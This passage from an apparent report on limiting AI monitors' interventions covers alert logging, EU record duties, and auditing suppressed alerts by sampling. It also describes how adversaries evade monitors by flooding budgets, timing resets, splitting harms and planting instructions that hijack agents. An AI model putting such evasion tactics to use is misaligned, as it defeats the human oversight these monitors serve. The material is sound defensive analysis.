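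With these fields, the company can replay a past month under a different limit. A replay at 150 interventions a day would list the 94 extra alerts that reviewers would have seen each day. It wouldn't show how the agents would have behaved after those interventions or how much less attentive the reviewers would have been.

### OpenAI's alert records

A company that buys its monitoring from a model developer gets only the records that the developer provides. OpenAI's misalignment monitoring checks whether an agent has understood its instructions when the agent transfers or gains access to sensitive data, or makes destructive changes. When the system raises an alert about a customer's software project, OpenAI sends the customer's server a message containing only the alert's ID. The customer's software then uses that ID to request the full record.

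According to OpenAI's *Retrieve a safety alert*, the record contains the time, the model, the type of concern, a reason, the request and response IDs, and whether OpenAI paused the request. There are four types of concern, one for each of the three situations above and one for anything else. The reason only describes the type. In OpenAI's example, the type is potentially unintended data access, and the reason restates this in a sentence.

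The reason can be empty, as it is for requests under zero data retention. A later version of the record, in OpenAI's *Safety*, can include a generated explanation, which OpenAI is temporarily offering for some alerts from customers with zero data retention. ChatGPT users whose chat has been paused can read a full explanation, but OpenAI can't give one in some cases, such as on mobile devices.

A record marked as paused shows that OpenAI registered a block, but doesn't confirm that the agent stopped. Because the monitor runs alongside the agent, the agent may finish a deletion before the monitor flags it. OpenAI advises customers whose requests it blocks to stop further actions, avoid automatic retries, save the relevant records and have someone check what the agent has already changed.

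OpenAI warns that its alerts "do not provide a complete audit history", and its documentation suggests several reasons:

- The monitoring doesn't cover requests made through one of its two main programming interfaces, Chat Completions.
- Customers have to set up alerts separately for each project and for their ChatGPT workspaces, so a project they forget sends them nothing.
- If a record is missing or incomplete, the customer may get the same error as for a mistyped number.

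The record also has no score, threshold or severity, and no field for alerts that OpenAI chose not to send, so a customer can't use these records to estimate what OpenAI's own limits let through. The customer should keep its own log of the agent's actions and include OpenAI's request numbers so that it can match the two sets of records.

### Record-keeping duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act will require "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The records must help people identify risks, track a system's performance after its sale and monitor its operation.

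Providers, who develop the system, must also keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise (activeMind.legal, *Article 19*). The same rule applies to deployers, who use the system (European Commission, *Article 26*). A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

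None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them without changing their content:

| System | Date the duties apply |
|---|---|
| High-risk because of its use, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk because it is part of a product under EU safety law, or is itself such a product | 2 August 2028 |
| Already on the market before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
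| Already on the market and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The articles don't mention suppressed alerts. An alert about a real danger seems to be an event that helps identify a risk, even if nobody saw it, so a cautious company would log it. Keeping the content for a month and the scores and rules for six months might satisfy the duty, but a company would need legal advice on whether the scores alone are enough. Being able to delete files probably doesn't make an ordinary coding agent high-risk under the Act, so many of the monitors discussed here will fall outside these rules.

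### Why reviewed alerts are a poor guide

The harm rate among reviewed alerts is a poor guide to the harm among suppressed ones when the reviewed alerts were picked for their high scores. The invented company picks its 56 interventions this way, and 10.7% of them concern real harm. Applying that rate to the 453 suppressed alerts gives about 49 harmful sessions a day, but there are only 3.

This is an example of the selective-labels problem, which arises when earlier decisions determine which outcomes are observed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as an example. A court can learn how defendants behave after release only from those it releases, and judges chose them partly because they seemed safe. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the core difficulty as evaluating a new system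 with data collected under the old one.

A version of this problem arises for AI monitors both when an alert is suppressed and when an action is blocked. A suppressed alert lets the action go ahead, so any harm is real, but nobody checks for it. A reviewer may check a blocked action, but can only judge what it would have done because it never ran. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) addresses the second difficulty in patients whose treatment decisions hid whether they could have recovered. It tests predictions separately on patients with certain outcomes and on those for whom experts had to guess. An AI company could likewise report confirmed harms separately from those based on reviewers' judgment.

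Statistical methods can correct for reviewing only some alerts, but they require conditions that a limit tends to break. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains a single answer only if the recorded information explains which cases were selected and every kind of case had some chance of selection. A reviewer who opens an alert because the customer's name looks familiar breaks the first condition unless the log records that reason. A strict score cut-off breaks the second because alerts below it have no chance of review. If the company draws a random sample from the suppressed alerts, both conditions hold by design.

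### Estimating the harms from a random sample

Over 30 days, the invented company suppresses 13,590 alerts. Suppose it reviews a random 10% of them, or 1,359, and finds 9 that concern real harm. If *k* is the number found and *f* is the share reviewed, then

estimated total = *k* / *f*

standard error ≈ √(*k*(1 − *f*)) / *f*

The estimate is 90 harmful alerts, with a standard error of about 28. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 45 to 165, and is lopsided because the sample contains so few harmful cases. That works out to between 1.5 and 5.5 suppressed harmful alerts a day.

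Even if the sample contained no harmful alerts, the rest could contain some. If *M* of the month's suppressed alerts were harmful, the chance that a 10% sample would miss all of them is about 0.9ᴹ, which falls to 5% when *M* is about 28. The company could therefore be 95% confident that it had suppressed no more than about 30 harmful alerts that month, or one a day.

| Share reviewed | Alerts reviewed | Hours, at five minutes each | Standard error if 90 are harmful | Upper limit if none are found |
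|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 272 | 23 | 66 | about 150 |
| 10% | 1,359 | 113 | 28 | about 30 |
| 25% | 3,398 | 283 | 16 | about 10 |

If the log held 90 harmful alerts, a 2% sample would still contain none of them about one time in six. The 10% sample is much more informative, but auditing it takes nearly four hours a day, almost as long as the reviewer now spends on live alerts. Someone else should do the audit, or it will use up the reviewer's attention, which the limit was meant to protect.

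The choice of which alerts to sample matters as much as the sample's size. U.S. Bank sampled alerts just below its caps, which works well for deciding whether to raise a cap slightly but gives a poor estimate of total harms. At the invented company, the 94 alerts a day just below the cut-off include one real harm. Applying that rate to all the suppressed alerts would give about 145 harms a month instead of 90.

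Mistakes by the auditors can distort the estimate even more. If they wrongly label just 1% of the harmless alerts as harmful, they add 13 or 14 false positives to the 9 real harms in the sample, and the estimate rises from 90 to about 225. A second person should therefore check every alert that the first labels harmful, which takes little time because there are few of them. Auditors also miss some harms, and planting known harmful cases in the sample can show how often.

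Automatic review can make the audit faster and more precise. Suppose a more careful model reads all 13,590 alerts and picks out 400, including 80 of the 90 real harms. People then check all 400, along with a random 5% of the remaining 13,190. This takes about 88 hours instead of 113, and the standard error falls from 28 to about 14. The random sample is essential because without it the company would have to assume that the model missed no harms.

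The standard error covers only the random sampling of alerts within that month. If a single misbehaving agent caused most of the harmful alerts, the next month's total could be very different. Intervening also would not have prevented all 90 harms, since some interventions would have come too late and reviewers would have missed some of the harms. Finding out how many harms a looser limit would prevent requires an experiment.

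### Sampling sessions without alerts

An audit of suppressed alerts can't find harms that the monitor never flagged. The invented company has about 284,730 sessions a month without an alert, and 30 of them are harmful. If auditors read 1,359 of these sessions, they would most likely find no harmful ones, and could conclude only that there were fewer than about 630 in total. They would have to read about 9,500 sessions on average to find one that was harmful, which would take nearly 800 hours at five minutes each.

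A sample read by people can rule out a very bad monitor but can't measure how well a good one performs. To cover more sessions, the company needs a second model to read a large random sample and pass suspicious cases to people. OpenAI has used AI judges this way on ordinary conversations, and they found some problems that users didn't appear to have noticed. The second model should differ from the monitor as much as possible, because similar models are likely to miss the same harms.

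The auditor should also check that the sample is drawn from all the traffic. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents doesn't cover less than 0.1% of their traffic, mostly from bespoke or local set-ups. A sample drawn from the monitor's records would leave out that traffic. A company can look for such gaps by comparing the monitor's list of sessions with an independent one, such as its billing records.

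The company will learn of some harms from customer complaints, security investigations or employees who notice damage. These are not a random sample, because obvious harms are noticed more often than subtle ones, but they take little work to study. For each one, the company should check the log for an alert that came before the damage. If a limit suppressed that alert, the log will show which limit it was.

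## How limits change the incentives of adversarial users

The estimates of suppressed harms so far assume that harmful sessions arrive at random, in which case last month's log is a reasonable guide to next month. But adversarial users, who mean to cause harm and want to avoid the monitor's interventions, can learn how a limit works and move their activity to wherever it suppresses alerts. Suppressed harms may then rise even though neither the monitor nor the limit has changed.

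### Four ways to exploit a predictable limit

If all users share one budget, an adversary can use it up with trivial alerts before doing anything serious.

Adversarial users who know when a monitor's budget will run low have a reason to wait until then. *To Warn or Not to Warn* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) studies a hospital that can check only a few of each day's suspicious accesses to patients' records. If the hospital paces its checks by the number of alerts it still expects, it will have few left by late evening, and an employee who improperly opens a record then runs little risk of being caught. The paper proposes that the hospital stop lowering its forecast once alerts become rare, so that some checks remain for the end of the day. A company could also vary when its budget resets.

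A threshold on size gives adversarial users a reason to split one large harm into several small ones. American banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000, and *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) describes how money launderers break large deposits into smaller ones. In 1996 the government added reports of suspicious activity, which can cover a run of deposits just under $10,000. An AI monitor can also catch this kind of splitting with the running total of small harms.

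An adversary can also stay just below the tier that a company always reviews. Schlenker, Xu and colleagues point out in *Don't Bury your Head in Warnings* that if a defender inspects only alerts from its most valuable systems, an attacker who learns this can attack the others indefinitely. Exempting the top tier from the limit still does some good, because it pushes the attacker towards smaller harms.

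### Flooding a shared budget

Suppose the invented company can review 60 alerts a day. On a normal day 56 alerts clear its threshold, so it reviews them all. One account then triggers another 544 high-scoring alerts, which brings the total to 600. If the reviewer picks at random, each alert has a one-in-ten chance of review. Of the 6 harmful sessions among the ordinary alerts, the reviewer now sees 0.6 on average. When there are more alerts than reviews, the chance is

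reviews available / (ordinary alerts + extra alerts)

How many ordinary alerts the company reviews depends on how it chooses which 60 alerts to review. The table assumes that the ordinary alerts come from accounts with only one or two alerts each.

| How the company chooses | Chance of review for each ordinary alert |
|---|---|
| Highest score first, when the extra alerts score higher | 0% |
| Random selection | 10% |
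| 40 reviews reserved for accounts with few alerts, the rest random | 72% |
| Pausing an account at its tenth alert | 91% |
| At most four reviews per account | 100% |
| One grouped message per account | 100% |

Random selection restores little coverage by itself, but it ensures that no alert is certain to escape, whatever the adversary does to the scores.

The table leaves out any real harm hidden among the 544 extra alerts. Four random reviews of that account would have a 0.7% chance of finding a single hidden harm, and a reviewer who receives a grouped message may open only a few of its entries. Pausing the account stops the hidden harm too, unless it came before the tenth alert. Hundreds of alerts from one account in a day justify reviewing the whole account. The company should therefore restrict an account more tightly as its alerts accumulate, as Claude Code does when it hands control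 back to the user after repeated blocks.

Per-account limits work only if accounts are hard to get. An adversary with 136 accounts could trigger four alerts from each and bring the chance of review back to one in ten. To counter this, the company could group alerts by something the accounts share, such as a payment method or nearly identical requests, and reserve some reviews for long-established accounts.

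*Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks* (2021) suggests that it would be a mistake to lift the limit during a flood of alerts so that nothing goes unread. The study models an operator who faces a mix of decoys and real attacks, and a tool that periodically highlights selected alerts so that the others don't distract the operator. Risk was lowest when the operator deliberately ignored some alerts. Because this result comes from a model, the company would have to run its own tests to find the right amount to ignore.

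An attacker can also benefit from a flood of alarms that nobody planned. Schlenker's team cites the 2013 attack on the American retailer Target, where security systems detected the attack but staff missed those alarms among all the others.

### Floods caused by fear of blame

Honest people can use up an intervention budget by reporting too much if they are punished for missing a harm but never for raising a false alarm. Takáts analysed this problem in banks, which are fined for failing to report money laundering but not for reporting innocent customers. If the fines are high enough, a bank's safest course is to report everything.

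Suppose 1% of transfers are money laundering, and a bank's checks correctly classify 90% of laundering transfers and 90% of legitimate ones. If the bank reports only the transfers that look suspicious, about one report in 12 concerns real laundering. If it reports every transfer, one in 100 does, and investigators learn nothing from the reports about where to look.

In Takáts's model, raising the fines first increases prosecutions and then reduces them. American figures roughly fit this pattern. Fines and restitution rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001 and banks filed more and more reports, but prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then fell. Many other things also changed in those years, so the figures are weak evidence that fines were the cause.

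Pressure on banks doesn't always produce useless reports. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks before and after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, and the additional reports were not all low-quality. Moderate pressure may improve reporting, and the harm Takáts describes may begin only when penalties become excessive.

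Takáts recommends lower fines and a small fee for each report. In an AI company, the equivalent of the bank is a team that writes detection rules and expects blame for any harm it misses. The company could give each team its own share of the intervention budget, so that a team's false alarms crowd out its own alerts instead of other teams' alerts.

### Choosing what to inspect at random

An adversary who knows which kinds of alert a company reviews will choose a harm that triggers a different kind. Game theorists study this as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a policy and the other observes it before acting. In *Audit Games*, Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013) apply the idea to organisations such as hospitals that can't check everything their staff do. The defender chooses the probability of inspecting each target and the size of the punishment. The adversary then attacks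 the target with the greatest expected gain.

If *g* is the adversary's gain from an attack that nobody reviews, *l* the loss from getting caught and *p* the chance of review, the expected gain is

(1 − *p*)*g* − *pl*

Suppose a company can review 60 alerts a day but receives 60 serious alerts and 120 minor ones, nearly all of them false. The adversary gains 10 from an unreviewed serious attack and 4 from an unreviewed minor one. A review always stops the attack, and the adversary loses 8, perhaps because they lose an account.

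| Policy | Serious alerts reviewed | Minor alerts reviewed | Adversary's best choice | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious alerts first | 100% | 0% | Minor attack | 4 |
| Every alert equally likely | 33% | 33% | Serious attack | 4 |
| Balanced | 50% | 25% | Either | 1 |

The balanced policy makes the two attacks equally attractive. With *p* as the chance of review for serious alerts and *q* for minor ones, the company solves

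10 − 18*p* = 4 − 12*q*

60*p* + 120*q* = 60

The solution is *p* = 50% and *q* = 25%, which means 30 random reviews of each type. Moving reviews from either type to the other would make one of the attacks worth more than 1.

The company could remove the remaining gain by doing 74 reviews a day or by raising the adversary's loss from 8 to a little over 11. Blocki and colleagues caution that punishment also does harm, such as creating a fearful workplace. A harsher ban from an AI company also does more damage when it falls on the wrong person.

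If the company cares much more about serious harm than minor harm, it can improve on the balanced policy by moving a few reviews from minor alerts to serious ones. Suppose the company loses 100 from a successful serious attack and 1 from a successful minor one. Under the balanced policy, the adversary is indifferent between the two and might choose the serious attack, which succeeds half the time, giving the company an expected loss of 50. Moving three reviews to serious alerts lowers the adversary's gain from a serious attack to 0.1 and raises the gain from a minor one to 1.3. The adversary then prefers the minor attack, and the company's expected loss falls below 1.

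Leaving some alerts unreviewed can also be right. Blocki's team proves that, when the best policy includes some punishment and doesn't always inspect the same target, a target should have no chance of review only if attacking it would be unattractive even if success were certain. Under the balanced policy, the adversary can expect a gain of 1 elsewhere, so a third type of attack worth 0.5 would need no reviews. But a company can only guess what an attack is worth to an adversary, so giving every type at least a small chance of review protects the company if it guesses wrong.

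Reviewers in real organisations also have different skills. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the model to inspectors who can each check only some targets. If only one employee understands a certain kind of alert, that person's hours limit the chance that such an alert is reviewed, no matter how many reviewers without that skill the company hires.

### How well random inspection works in simulations

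Schlenker and colleagues based their model on a US Air Force unit that investigates signs of computer intrusion. Their policy assigned alerts to analysts at random, with probabilities weighted by the damage an attack could do and the time each analyst needed. In simulations with ten analysts and four types of alert, an undetected attack caused a loss of between 1 and 10. The average loss was 7.52 under their policy, 9.09 when analysts took the highest-priority alerts first and 9.65 under simple random assignment. Random assignment therefore did better than the priority rule only when the defender chose the probabilities carefully, and the loss was large even under the best policy.

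*Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested a similar idea on 28 days of access records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center. An alert might mean that an employee had opened a neighbour's or a colleague's file. The policy capped the number of reviews for each type of alert and randomized the order in which the types were reviewed. A fixed order, with the most damaging type first, generally did very poorly because simulated employees could predict it and choose another type. Under the random policy, 90 reviews a day were enough to deter every simulated violation, although there were about 420 alerts.

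The team chose the gains and penalties and assumed that employees calculate perfectly, so a real hospital shouldn't expect 90 reviews to deter everyone. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) criticises several earlier models, including Schlenker's, for assuming that both sides know the number of false alerts in advance or that the defender sets priorities before seeing any alerts. A company can avoid the second assumption by recalculating its probabilities as the day's alerts arrive. The simulations are better evidence against fixed priorities than for any particular set of probabilities.

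### Warning that a session may be reviewed

Warning users can help the same number of reviews prevent more harm. In the two-type example, the company uses 30 reviews on 60 serious alerts, so half of serious attacks succeed. Suppose it instead warns the users behind 54 of those alerts, chosen at random, and uses all 30 reviews on those 54. An adversary who sees a warning then faces a 56% chance of review and has nothing to gain from continuing. Only the 10% of adversaries who get no warning go ahead, so serious attacks succeed 10% of the time instead of 50%.

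In their 2019 study, Yan and colleagues used data on more than 10 million accesses to calculate the best mixture of warnings and reviews for the Vanderbilt hospital. When deterring honest users did little harm, this mixture improved the hospital's expected result over the best policy without warnings by 16% with 30 reviews a day and by 77% with 70.

In some conditions, the best policy never reviews an alert for which it gave no warning. An adversary could therefore give up whenever a warning appears and try again until none does. To prevent this, the team reserves 1% or 5% of the reviews for people who make repeated attempts. With 50 reviews a day, the 5% reserve reduced the improvement from 47% to 43%, a modest loss for closing the loophole. The defence depends on recognising repeated attempts by the same person, which is easier with hospital staff than with anonymous users who can open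 new accounts.

Warnings also deter people with good reasons to continue. At Vanderbilt, 18.6% of users who received a warning abandoned their request, and nearly all of them were presumably honest, since real violations are rare. At that rate, the 54 warnings in the example would lead about ten honest users a day to abandon legitimate work. The hospital had not optimised its warnings, so clearer wording or staff training might reduce that number.

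### Flooding people with approval prompts

Attackers have also used repeated interventions to wear people down. Many companies ask employees to confirm a login by tapping "approve" on their phones. *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes how attackers with a stolen password sent hundreds of these prompts. Some users approved one by accident, out of annoyance, or because they assumed it was genuine.

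Weinert (2022) of Microsoft reported in *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* that about 1% of users approve the first simple prompt they receive. If every further prompt had the same independent chance, an attacker who sent 100 prompts would get at least one approval 63% of the time, compared with 5% for five prompts. This is only a rough guide, because people may become more suspicious or more tired as prompts repeat, but it shows why a cap on prompts helps. However, an attacker who uses up the day's prompts could lock the real user out.

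Number matching is a better defence. The login screen displays a number, and the user must type it into the phone to approve the request. A user who didn't start the login can't see the number, so an attacker achieves nothing by sending more prompts. Weinert reported that number matching, together with details of the app and location, eliminated these attacks in Microsoft's studies of live customer environments. Microsoft made number matching compulsory for its authenticator's push notifications from 8 May 2023, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Authenticator to Enforce Number Matching*. But an advisory from CISA (2025) and its partners still lists repeated prompting among the frequent methods of Scattered Spider, a criminal group.

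The solution doesn't transfer directly to AI agents. A user who started an agent's session could see any number on the screen, so asking them to match it wouldn't distinguish a dangerous command from a routine one. Asking the user to type the name of the database the agent is about to delete might work better, because it draws attention to the consequence. Companies would need to test this, since people can learn to copy a name without thinking.

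Refused prompts can be evidence of an attack. CISA advises companies to investigate them, because a login prompt appears only after someone has entered the correct password. Microsoft's system raises a user's risk level when a suspicious login fails to get approval, and a company can then require a new password. Similarly, if a user refuses several requests from an agent, the company should check whether a planted instruction has taken over the agent. A cooldown that only hid the next request would suppress that evidence.

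### Publishing limits or keeping them secret

Keeping the limit's rules secret helps, because an adversary who doesn't know when the budget resets can't wait for the reset. But employees can leak the rules, and users can infer them from what happens in their own sessions. Blocki and colleagues argue that an audit policy, like a cryptographic algorithm, should remain secure even when everyone knows it.

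Random inspection passes that test. In the two-type example, publishing the 50% and 25% chances of review would give the adversary no advantage, since the calculation already assumes the adversary knows them. The company only has to hide which alerts were drawn. Publishing the chances can even prevent attacks, because a high chance of review deters only people who know about it. But anyone who learns a fixed cut-off knows exactly which actions are safe from review.

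Takáts describes a compromise in which banking authorities deliberately leave "suspicious" vague so that launderers can't rely on simple rules and banks have to keep learning. The vagueness also leaves honest banks uncertain, and an uncertain bank that fears a fine is likely to report more.

An AI company could reasonably publish the kinds of behaviour it monitors, the penalties, the way to appeal and the fact that every account has some chance of review. It could withhold exact score thresholds, reset times and how much of the intervention budget is left. It should also tell users that the monitor's interventions are limited, so that they don't rely too much on the absence of an intervention.

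### Honest users who look like attackers

Rules that count alerts per account penalise heavy use. At the invented company's false-positive rate of 0.5%, an honest customer with 1,000 sessions a day would trigger about 5 false alerts a day. If these arrived independently, a rule that pauses accounts at their tenth alert in a day would pause this customer about once a month. It would pause an honest customer with 3,000 sessions a day on more than nine days in ten.

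Counting alerts as a share of sessions is fairer to large customers but can be unfair to small ones. About one in twenty honest accounts with ten sessions would have at least one false alert by chance, and a single alert gives an account of that size a rate of 10%, twenty times the average. The company could instead pause an account at ten alerts or at three times the number expected for its volume, whichever is higher. The customer with 1,000 sessions would then be paused at 15 alerts in a day, a number it would almost never reach by chance. However, an adversary who takes over a large account could do more before it is paused, so the exemption for severe alerts should apply whatever the account's size.

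Some honest users will exceed any such allowance. A security researcher may spend all day on requests that resemble attacks, so their work will normally cause false alerts. The company could verify these users and compare each one with their own past activity. If many employees share one business account, the company should count alerts for each employee so that one person's behaviour doesn't stop everyone's work.

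An outsider could also use these rules against an honest user. If an agent reads a web page that contains planted instructions, it may trigger repeated alerts, and an automatic suspension would punish the user for the outsider's attack. Pausing the agent is still sensible, because it may be about to do damage, but a person should check who or what caused the alerts before suspending the user's account.

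## Testing whether a limited monitor prevents more harm

Since a replay of past alerts can't show how reviewers and agents would respond to a limit, the company also has to try the limit out, in stages that keep the risk small:

1. Replay a month of logged traffic under several limits, and drop any that would have suppressed too many confirmed harms.
2. Run the most promising limit silently on live traffic. The software records which alerts it would suppress, while the monitor goes on intervening as before.
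3. Apply the limit to a random share of the traffic.
4. Compare harm and workload together, then extend the limit, change it or withdraw it.

The silent run can catch faults that a replay misses, such as a budget that resets in the wrong time zone. It also shows whether the threshold still suits current traffic. If the invented company's monitor would have used all 56 interventions by noon on several days, the threshold is probably out of date. But the silent run doesn't change anyone's workload, so it can't measure how the limit affects attention.

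### Assigning the limit at random

The company should choose whether to randomize sessions or users based on how the limit is supposed to help. An automatic block affects one session, so the company can randomize sessions. Approval prompts may wear a user down over weeks, so the company should randomize users when testing a limit on prompts.

A limit's effect on a reviewer's attention is harder to test because limited and unlimited sessions share the same reviewer. Suppose the company limits half its sessions. Its one reviewer then gets about 28 alerts a day from the limited half and 255 from the rest, and is equally tired when reading both. If the reviewer acts on 65% of true alerts at that volume, as assumed earlier, they stop about 2 harms a day in the limited half and 3 in the other. The limit appears to make things worse, although applying it to every session would raise harms stopped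 from 3.6 a day to 5.4. The company should instead apply the limit to whole days or weeks chosen at random, or to some reviewers and not others.

The test should compare the limited monitor with the same monitor without a limit, and also with no intervention, because both versions might do more harm than good. To avoid letting disasters happen, the company can keep automatic blocks for severe harms in every group. It can test those harms separately with planted commands that never run, as Anthropic did with its 1,053 testers.

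Measuring a difference in harm takes a long time. Of the 9 harmful sessions that the invented company's monitor flags each day, the limited version lets 3.6 through and the unlimited version lets 5.4 through. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the company would need to run each version for about 22 days and have auditors later examine every alert. If the auditors examined a random 10% of alerts, the company would need to run each version for about 220 days. The auditing would take nearly 1,900 hours either way.

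Testing with planted cases is quicker. The cases have to enter through the monitor like ordinary sessions, so that the limit can suppress interventions on them. Under the same assumptions, the company would stop 54% of them with the limit and 36% without it, and about 120 cases in each group would be enough to detect the difference. The result would cover only the kinds of harm somebody thought to plant, so the company still needs to audit real traffic.

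### Why detection scores don't settle the matter

Vasudev and colleagues tested a failure predictor that was accurate but still made one agent do much worse. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same problem in simulated robot arms, which AI models controlled from camera images and written instructions. The team saved the state of each run at regular intervals, then restarted it many times from the same point. In some restarts the robot carried on, and in others it first paused and backed away. The team also calculated how much would be lost by stopping the attempt and starting again.

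Let *p* be the share of attempts that fail, *r* the share of failures that the monitor catches, *s* the average saving from a true alarm and *c* the average cost of a false one. Acting on the alarms is cheaper than never intervening only if the false-positive rate is below

*p* / (1 − *p*) × *r* × *s* / *c*

One monitor raised an alarm when the arm had stopped making progress. A true alarm ended an attempt that would have failed 87 steps early, which saved the equivalent of about 0.09 resets. A false alarm ended an attempt that would have succeeded, a loss equivalent to about 1.24 resets. With 13.7% of attempts failing and 88% of failures caught, the monitor would break even at a false-positive rate of 1.0%, but its actual rate was 7.3%.

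In the two main conditions, which used the stronger robot controllers, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues could not show that any real monitor did better on their cost measure than never intervening. Even a detector that caught every failure immediately would have done better only if it raised false alarms on less than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful attempts. The usual measures of detection and timing favoured the real monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons, but the cost measure favoured them over never intervening in none of 15.

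When an alarm made the robot back away and resume instead of fully resetting, the excess cost was 3.1 to 13.4 times smaller. That still wasn't enough to show a benefit under the main conditions. With weaker controllers, which failed more often, in three of six tests one monitor had a lower cost than never intervening.

All the failures in these simulations were attempts that ran out of time, so they broke nothing and a true alarm saved very little. A true alarm would save far more, making *s* far larger, if an agent were about to delete customer records. If the invented company uses automatic blocks and values preventing one harm as much as avoiding 100 false alarms, its limited monitor breaks even at a false-positive rate of 6% and has an actual rate of 0.5%. Its unlimited monitor breaks even at 9% and has an actual rate of 5%. Both monitors are therefore better than no intervention, but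 the earlier calculation favoured keeping the limit, so passing the break-even test doesn't show that a company has chosen the best limit.

A monitor can also get a high detection score without predicting failures. Every failed robot run lasted until the time limit, so a score that only counted steps separated failures from successes perfectly. For coding agents, *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) warns that a predictor may only be detecting which tasks are hard. It recommends judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure, and giving every method the same number of attempts. Otherwise, an agent that restarts after each alarm may do better just because it gets more tries.

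Random interventions are a useful control. Vasudev and colleagues tested an agent that answered 57% of questions correctly without a monitor, 51% with their monitor, and 49% with the same number of interventions made at random. Most of the damage therefore came from interrupting the agent at all, and better timing recovered little of it. However, beating random interventions is weak evidence that a monitor works, because in the robot tests a monitor whose scores the researchers had deliberately reversed also did so.

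People can also judge an agent worse when it intervenes more often. In *HALO*, Pei, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that offer help unasked, such as reminding someone about a missing travel document. Twenty annotators judged 8,000 responses from ten models. At 623 matched moments, Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened 29 percentage points more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but the share of its responses that annotators accepted was 15 points lower. It gained 6 points from extra interventions that they welcomed and lost 21 from intervening when it should have stayed silent.

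A pair of Qwen models showed the opposite. The one that intervened 27 points more often had an acceptance rate 14 points higher, mainly because the other often did too little. The models in each pair differ in other ways, so neither comparison isolates the effect of intervening more. The annotators also judged each response separately, so their ratings don't reflect how people feel about repeated interruptions over a day. The two pairs still show why a test should score warranted silence as well as missed interventions. One model in the study almost never stayed silent, so it was never wrongly silent, yet annotators rejected 45% of its responses.

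### What hospital programmes measured

Hospitals have cut alarms for years, and many programmes report that they did so safely, but their evidence that alarms fell is usually much stronger than their evidence that patients stayed safe. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* lists one programme that adjusted heart-rate and breathing-rate limits by 15% and cut unneeded alarms by 43%, reportedly without compromising safety, though that programme's study had no random assignment. Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, reviewed 13 publications and judged the safety effects of alarm management uncertain.

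A Mayo Clinic programme for newborns shows the difficulty. In *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, McCauley, Schroeder and colleagues (2021) widened the oxygen limits, lengthened the alarm delay from 10 to 20 seconds and tried a new sensor. Oxygen alarms that stopped by themselves fell from 14 to 5 per patient-hour. Infants spent 50% of their time in the target oxygen range both before and after, and the team concluded that the changes had introduced no harm.

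But the programme had no control group, and a few dangerous episodes might not show up in an average. Time outside the range could have shifted from mild drops to severe ones without changing the 50%. The team also collected only 30 infant-days of data at each setting. If a serious event normally happened once in 100 infant-days and the new settings doubled that rate, 30 infant-days would still be more likely than not to include none.

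Even in a randomized trial, an intervention may reach too few cases to change the overall result. In *Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms*, Bonafide, Localio and colleagues randomly chose four of eight hospital units where staff would meet to discuss the patients with the most alarms and could adjust their monitors. Those patients had 97 fewer alarms a day than patients nobody discussed, but staff discussed less than one patient per unit per day, so the units' overall alarm rates didn't change.

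The researchers also looked for emergencies among the patients discussed, and found no calls for the resuscitation team and 26 for the rapid response team. They attributed none of the 26 to the programme. Even if all 580 discussions had concerned different patients, a true rate of one in 190 could still have produced no resuscitation calls. A trial would need roughly 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of a harm from one patient in 1,000 to two.

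Two randomised trials focused on patients' outcomes. One was the recovery-room experiment described earlier, in which a lower alarm threshold left more patients short of oxygen. The other, *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* (Pu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), studied alarms that sound when a patient at risk of falling starts to get up. The researchers recruited 18 wards in Melbourne and randomly chose when each pair of wards would change its practice and whether it would reduce the alarms or stop using them. Staff could still use an alarm if they judged it essential.

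The trial is a good model for testing a limit on an AI monitor. Before it began, managers and clinicians from the hospitals decided that the alarms would justify their costs only if they prevented at least two falls per 1,000 bed-days. The researchers then checked every month whether falls had risen by more than that, and would have stopped the trial if they had. An AI company could likewise decide in advance how many extra harms would make it withdraw a limit, because once it had seen the results it could easily call any rise acceptable.

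Reducing the alarms narrowly passed the test, since the largest plausible rise was just under the margin of two falls per 1,000 bed-days. For wards told to eliminate the alarms, the largest plausible rise was 3.68, so the result was uncertain. Wards with the usual alarms had about 10 falls per 1,000 bed-days, so reducing alarms could pass even if falls rose by about a fifth. Injuries from falls were rarer, and the trial couldn't rule out an increase in injuries of more than half.

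The wards assigned to reduce alarms were also within their target range in only 22 of 45 monthly measurements, which makes the groups more alike and a harmful change harder to detect. No earlier trial had found that these alarms prevent falls. Limiting an alarm that has no effect will look safe, which is another reason to include a group with no intervention.

### Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions

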